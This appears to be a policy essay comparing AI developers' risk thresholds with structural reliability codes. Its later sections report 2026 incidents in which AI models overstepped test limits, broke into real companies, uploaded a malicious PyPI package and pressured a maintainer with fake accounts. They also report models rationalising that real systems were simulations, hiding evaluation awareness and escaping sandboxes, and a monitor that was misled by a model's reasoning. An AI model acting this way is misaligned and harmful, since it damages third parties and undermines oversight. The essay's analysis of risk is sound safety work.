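This test is stricter than it may appear. If AI speeds up work on algorithms but cannot build data centres, computing power will still only triple. To reach the 81-fold gain, algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which ordinarily takes three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough. The earlier text referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and Anthropic (2026) revised it in April to rule out the reading that doubled productivity would suffice.

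OpenAI has a threshold of the same kind but at a different level. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If progress in 2024 had been the ninefold gain in Anthropic's example, a full year at five times that rate would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

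*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, argues that a threshold of five times is too permissive when Anthropic uses two. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and has not defined a "generational" improvement or how long "several months" is. The critique proposes halting development when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two months. That threshold would be easier to check, but its level would still need to be justified.

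OpenAI argues that faster AI progress could create new risks more quickly than its oversight can detect them, and Anthropic argues that it could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. These are reasons to monitor the speed of progress, but they do not show why the threshold should be a twofold or a fivefold acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially.

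In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

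METR also made its own measurement. Its staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results, which come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores.

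| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier real work.

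The confidence interval includes two, so the measurement is not precise enough to tell whether the rate is above or below the threshold. METR also used progress up to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's policy calls for a period without significant help from AI. If AI had already made progress 10 percent faster in METR's baseline period, a rate of 1.9 times that pace would be 2.1 times the pace without AI.

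Outsiders cannot settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

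Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, so it can act before it has a conclusive measurement. However, an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

A model could also cross the threshold without posing a high risk. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's plan for models beyond the threshold includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, and outside review of its risk reports.

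OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common industry-wide limits that would also start from recent progress. They would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki extrapolates from that progress and expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

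Davidmanheim objects that companies split text into units, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the models score 0.77 and 0.67 per token, and only the second would have passed Pachocki's range. Measuring the error per word or per character would avoid this problem, but the limit would still come from a trend in capabilities rather than an estimate of harm. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

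### Thresholds that start from harm

Other thresholds start from a disaster that the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible way for it to cause such harm, can measure it, and finds that the harm would be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

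OpenAI then works backwards to a level of capability. For biological weapons, it starts from an attack by people who lack expert knowledge. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI warns that capability at the Critical level could cause millions of deaths, and its rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

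OpenAI cannot test the scenario itself, so it tests parts of it. Its evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached the threshold. Its advisers then weigh the model's scores with other evidence, such as expert opinion.

Anthropic's policy also describes who might cause harm and how a model could help them. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model crosses this second threshold if a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead. Google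 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar system of "critical capability levels". It reports narrowing their definitions to the threats that most need strict controls (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

Even these thresholds involve a comparison with existing technology. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, the standard does not loosen as models improve. Suppose ten successive models each make a novice 20 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see ten small increases, but the tenth model would make success about six times as likely as it was before the first.

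Laws use much lower levels of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU Code, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its financial threshold is at most a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's other framework. Anthropic's policy gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence. Separate documents cover the legal definitions.

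### Severity without probability

EN 1990 pairs each class of consequences with a failure probability, such as about 1 in 10 million a year for a grandstand. AI rules that refer to "more than 50 deaths" or "thousands" of deaths specify only the class of consequences. Without a maximum probability, a regulator cannot tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster each year is acceptable.

The developers' texts state their risk standards in words instead of numbers. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI goes further in its governance framework, reporting that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", allowing for suitable safety margins.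 But it judges this using tiers that describe what a model can do, and neither the tiers nor the rule for accepting risk contains a numerical probability. Two models in the same tier could therefore differ a hundredfold in the chance that someone uses them to cause a disaster.

Signatories of the EU Code commit to ultimately estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and Anthropic says its new risk reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. METR judged the catastrophic risks of the mid-July models to be "low", without giving a figure that readers could compare with a limit.

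A made-up example shows what a numerical estimate requires. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt an attack that could kill more than 50 people, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 percent a year. If half of the groups use a new AI model that triples their chance of success, the yearly chance rises to about 2 percent.

| Situation | Groups that get help | Chance of a successful attack per year |
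|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1.0% |
| Model without safeguards | 25 | 2.0% |
| Model whose safeguards stop nine in ten | 2.5 | 1.1% |

Tests of the model can help estimate how much it improves an attacker's chances, and tests of the safeguards can help estimate how many attackers they stop. The number of groups and their chance of success without AI have to be estimated from other sources. If that chance of success were 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, every probability in the table would be ten times lower, and we could not detect the difference by testing the model.

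SaferAI, a French research organisation, published models of this general kind for AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2025. The models break an attack into steps and use expert judgement to convert an AI model's scores on hacking tests into estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. The results are subject to the weaknesses of those judgements, much like the estimates of human error in structural design. But readers can at least see a wrong assumption about the number of attackers in such a model, which they could not do if it were hidden behind a phrase like "significantly more likely".

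The thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Basis | What it is compared with | Numerical probability of harm stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities | Practice | The most advanced general-purpose models | No |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ training operations | Practice | The state of the art, through updates | No |
| EU Code: "similarly safe" models | Practice | A model already shown to comply | No |
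| OpenAI: safeguards adjusted for marginal risk | Practice | A rival's safeguards and the existing level of risk | No |
| Anthropic: accelerated AI progress | Rate | Progress without significant help from AI | No |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Rate, or superhuman research ability | The company's progress in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI: High biological and chemical capability | Harm scenario | A novice with the tools of 2021 | No |
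| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Harm scenario | Scarce human experts, with AI no better than in 2023 | No |
| OpenAI: severe harm | Severity of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI: systemic risk, written to meet SB 53 and the EU Code | Severity of harm | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | No |

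## What the structural case implies for AI thresholds

A code committee can copy the calculated reliability of old buildings without knowing how often they collapse, as long as those buildings have a long and visible record, people accept that record, and conditions stay the same. A regulator who judges a new AI model by comparing it with existing ones relies on the same argument, but its premises hold much less well for frontier AI than for ordinary buildings.

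### A short record of similar models

Suppose that ten leading models have each been in use for three years without causing a catastrophe. With thirty model-years, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the annual rate per model. If the true rate were that high, ten such models would cause about one catastrophe a year. To support an annual rate of one in a million, all ten would have to run for 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

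Even the 10 percent bound is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the models fail independently, but developers build them with similar methods. If all ten shared a flaw that would make them fail together, their three years of service would count only once, and the upper bound would be 63 percent a year. Real models lie between these cases. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and found similar results in models from other providers.

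A developer could count conversations instead of model-years. Three million independent conversations without a given kind of mistake would bound its rate at one in a million. This works for common faults in ordinary use but helps little with failures that need rare circumstances. Engineers in Angers similarly learned little from eleven years of ordinary traffic about how the bridge would behave under soldiers in a gale.

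AI failures are also harder to notice than a fallen bridge. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The earliest of the three incidents it found dated from April, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Developers can't do this kind of search when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they don't have the transcripts.

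Society has also not agreed on how much risk it will accept from AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call for a public discussion of this question and consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. Regulators in other industries have already done so. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Widespread use of AI is a poor substitute for such a decision, because people who use a chatbot may have accepted its wrong answers but not a chance that the model attacks a stranger's computers, and the stranger has not agreed to any risk.

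The last premise, stable conditions, fails most clearly. Ellingwood trusted experience as a guide only to slowly changing technologies. Engineers had decades to learn from one type of bridge, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much from it. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had published test results for Mythos 5.2. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on AI risk to this pace of change.

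### Why comparison is still useful

Comparisons still have some value despite these weaknesses, because direct estimates of harm also rest on little evidence. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, are ideal in theory. But they consider today's risk estimates highly unreliable, and warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A harm estimate for AI is notional in much the same way as a beam's failure probability, since both depend on the analyst's assumptions.

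A comparison can still be correct despite some errors in those assumptions. Suppose an analyst estimates that attackers would succeed 0.020 times a year with an accepted model and 0.015 times with a new one. If the analyst has counted only a tenth of the attackers, the true figures are 0.20 and 0.15, but attackers would still succeed a quarter less often with the new model.

*MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing an AI system that replaces an existing process, takes this approach when nobody can establish how often either the old or the new system is right. The correct answers may arrive late, cost too much to obtain or be unknowable. Evaluators can still compare the two systems, for example on predictability and capability. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation is a precedent. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

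Comparison can also keep regulators from imposing costly rules that prevent little harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues helped to popularise the idea of marginal risk in AI with their 2024 paper on open foundation models, which anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to such models. If a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk. The framework therefore recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. It also acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm people could do with the model later.

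Regulators can apply such tests now. If they waited for reliable estimates of how likely rare disasters are, they would have to approve models without any test or block them all in the meantime.

### When the baseline is unsafe

Showing that a new system is no riskier than an old one justifies the new system only if the old one was acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies marginal risk to the evaluation of tenders for public contracts. It subtracts the risk of having two people evaluate each tender from the risk of having one person do it with an AI system. The risk covers fairness, security, reliability and several other qualities. Public procurement rules already accept evaluation by two people, so the paper does not have to argue that this baseline is acceptable. A developer who compares a new model with a rival's has no prior decision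 that the rival's model is acceptable.

A developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very high. A commenter on the online essay *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome and has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.3 percent. Without the third developer, it would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4 percent, so the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points.

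The essay itself points out that a developer can pass a test of marginal risk by splitting the same increase in risk among more models released over the same period. If the limit is 1 point per model, a developer planning an increase of 3 points can release three models rather than one. The essay suggests limiting the rate of increase instead, although increases from several developers would still add up.

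Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible tool and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. In October 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, they counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, at least six of which referred to this kind of comparison. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

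Before relaxing its own safeguards, a company would need to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies struggle to judge even their own models and safeguards, and seldom publish enough for others to judge them.

The third condition depends on the kind of harm. A second unprotected model may help attackers little if an equally good one is already available, though it could help those who don't know about the first, find it hard to use, or can do more with both. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the risk grows with the number of users. If an unsafe model gives such advice in one conversation in a million, a company that removes its safeguards exposes all its users to that rate, whatever its rivals do. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that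 a second model could double the risk if each has a 1 percent chance of causing it.

AI standards can fall suddenly, when one company lowers its own and others follow, or gradually, through many small steps that each seem harmless. Structural codes have drifted too, but engineers could at least look for a rise in collapses, and code committees don't lower a target because one builder has failed to meet it.

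New capabilities weaken the comparison further. Experience with many short struts does not show whether a long one will buckle, and experience with a model that cannot run a laboratory protocol does not show how much harm could come from a model that can, however many conversations it covers. A regulator can compare the two models on tasks both can do, but the danger may come from a task only the new one can do.

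### Misconfigured tests as gross errors

The reliability calculation for a beam assumes that builders follow the drawings. Similarly, a test of an AI model's hacking skills assumes that the test environment is sealed. That assumption was false in the four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026.

All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. According to Anthropic, the target in one exercise had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data.

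Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers install Python software from. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

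The open connection was a gross error, like the missing dowels in the roof at Jyväskylä. A correct score for hacking skill would not have revealed it. A model that reliably stopped when it saw signs of a real target would have compensated for the error, as a strong beam compensates for a builder's small mistake. Most of these models did not stop. The research model did, but that may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points.

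Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains the change. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

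Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before. For instance, one model had justified fixing prices in a business simulation. The company does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment, but they changed its view of how severe the consequences can be. Sibly and Walker explained the failures of enlarged bridge designs in a similar way.

The total-probability formula separates the chance of a faulty test environment from the chance of harm once there is a fault, and the latter varies greatly with the situation. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and found break-ins in six of them, or 1 in 23,500. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a simulated exercise whose only solution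 lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent.

If those last two rates carried over to real tests, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would cut the harm from faulty environments by 60 percent. A check that caught 70 percent of the faults would cut it by 70 percent, and doing both would cut it by 88 percent. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high for this purpose, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

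AISI's own incident is harder to call a gross error, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its standard practice for such tests at the time, though it has since stopped. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. A regulator who compared this test with standard practice would have found nothing wrong, because the internet access that made the incident possible was part of that practice.

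In OpenAI's incident, the models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated a hack lasting several days through an unsanctioned message board. Within a few months, similar tests had failed through an accidental connection, a deliberate one and an escape. A rule requiring every developer to check for accidental connections would have prevented only the first.

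A comparison with an earlier model also helped justify Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and the results were still comparable to those of the earlier model, Mythos Preview. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A committee calibrating a structural code could make the same mistake if it accepted a slightly weaker design because the change was smaller than the scatter in its data.

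### What capability thresholds leave out

To apply a capability threshold, a developer measures what a model can do under test conditions. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training, and easier to measure than risk itself. But a capability measurement does not include how willing the model is to cause harm, how well the safeguards work, how many people try to misuse the model, or whether someone has left a connection open.

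The incidents show why these omissions matter. The internal research model and Mythos 5 were about equally capable, so a threshold for hacking skill would put them in the same class, even though only the research model stopped its attack. The three break-ins disclosed in July needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a model well below a threshold for advanced hacking might have carried them out.

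Safeguards make a similar difference. The models ran without the usual protections so that the tests could measure their full ability. Anthropic later found that the filters it ships with its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it analysed in depth. A model can therefore pose very different risks inside and outside a test, even though its capability is the same.

In structural terms, a capability threshold is closer to a limit on the size of the load than to a target for β. Engineers pay more attention to a building that can hold a thousand people than to a shed, but they cannot tell from the building's capacity how likely it is to fall.

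### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a beam in a laboratory, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports AISI's finding that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

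A change like this can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose that both would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, and that both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 72 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 0.28 percent of all tests. If the newer one recognises 80 percent, it misbehaves in 0.20 percent. The newer model looks almost 30 percent safer, although the two are equally safe in use. An error that affects both models equally does little to distort a comparison, but this error grows as models improve.

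The bias can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote in their reasoning that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so they might behave better in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In their replications, Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to justify its belief that it was in a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

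Nobody yet knows how large the overall bias is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A structural engineer could recalibrate a faulty testing machine against a known weight, but evaluators have no model whose true behaviour they know.

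The load on an AI system can also depend on its design. Attackers can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, whereas a roof doesn't collect more snow because it is weak. An average level of safety across all models, which is roughly what a code committee aims for across buildings, would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from deliberate misuse.

### Labels and measurement conventions

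CEN labels its failure probabilities as notional, and developers could similarly label their thresholds as relative. A company would state that its model is no more dangerous than a named model under named tests, instead of calling it safe. The label should include the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

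A company that had to publish the increase over both baselines could not present a rising total as a series of negligible steps. Labels are easy to add, but they only inform people. Readers still mistake structural targets for forecasts despite the note in EN 1990, and labelling a baseline does not limit how far it can drift.

Developers also need agreed measurement conventions, much as JCSS prescribes standard distributions for calculating β. Two tests in Anthropic's September assessment show why. In the first, the model received the hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In the second, it worked on coding tasks that it could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

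| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A company could use the second test, but not the first, to show that Opus 4.8 was at least as safe as Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 is the best of the eight models on one test and third from worst on the other. Anthropic has reservations about using such tests to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

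If each company chooses its own tests, it can choose the ones its model passes. A fixed public test would prevent this, but developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not. A regulator could fix the rules (which actions count as harmful, which safeguards are on, how many runs to make and how to report uncertainty) and keep changing the tasks. Older models would then need to be retested alongside new ones, because scores on different tasks would not be comparable.

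### Incident records and quality controls

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so regulators could learn faster from smaller failures and near misses. AISI recorded one case in which a misconfigured hacking test was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The incident did no damage, but it combined the two conditions that mattered in Anthropic's simulated exercise, an impossible task and a way out.

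An incident record for AI would have to include active searches, because victims may not notice a break-in. To check its first results, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The record should include the number of transcripts searched, since six break-ins in 141,006 runs and six in sixty would call for very different responses. A good record of near misses could show whether a certain kind of error was becoming more common, but it would not provide a rate of catastrophes, because nobody knows how many near misses occur for each catastrophe.

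Companies that publish their incidents also risk looking worse than those that never search for them. Confidential reporting may be one way around this. The Dutch construction industry has a system that lets people report mistakes without publicity. A regulator could require reports of serious incidents and let companies report near misses in confidence.

JCSS ties its targets to assumptions about supervision and checking, and AI developers could do the same for their thresholds. For a hacking test, the assumptions would include a sealed environment, live monitoring and a named person who has checked every route to the internet. The instructions in Anthropic's exercises stated that there was no internet access, but there was. Writing down an assumption is therefore useful only if someone tests it. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models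 without safeguards. AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

The checks also need to be independent of the model, just as a second engineer checking a design should not rely on the first engineer's drawing, which may be wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

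### A separate limit on harm

For ordinary faults in familiar uses, a comparison with past practice may be enough if it is backed by a good incident record. For capabilities with no record, such as helping to design a new pathogen, a regulator also needs a limit based on harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each specified in advance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate expected harm by tracing each path from a hazard to the resulting harm and judging how likely and how severe that harm is.

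Regulators could use these estimates despite their uncertainty by requiring developers to add safeguards until even the highest estimate meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for an attack that kills more than fifty people with a model's help, and experts' estimates for a new model range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The estimates alone do not settle whether the model passes, because the limit falls within their range. Under this rule, the safeguards would have to stop nine in ten of the attacks that the model makes possible.

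The rule gives the developer a definite task even though the experts disagree by a factor of a hundred. It would also block some safe models, and people would lose the benefits of those models. A regulator could soften the rule by copying the two risk levels in British nuclear regulation. It would ban models above the upper level and require developers to reduce risk as far as practicable for models between the two.

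Companies that produce their own risk estimates would have a reason to keep them low, so the regulator should commission at least some of the estimates from people with no stake in the release. It could then do as Koessler and colleagues recommend and work out the capability at which the estimated risk reaches the limit. Developers would still test for capabilities, but the threshold would come from a stated level of harm. The regulator could revise the threshold when incidents showed that the estimates were wrong.
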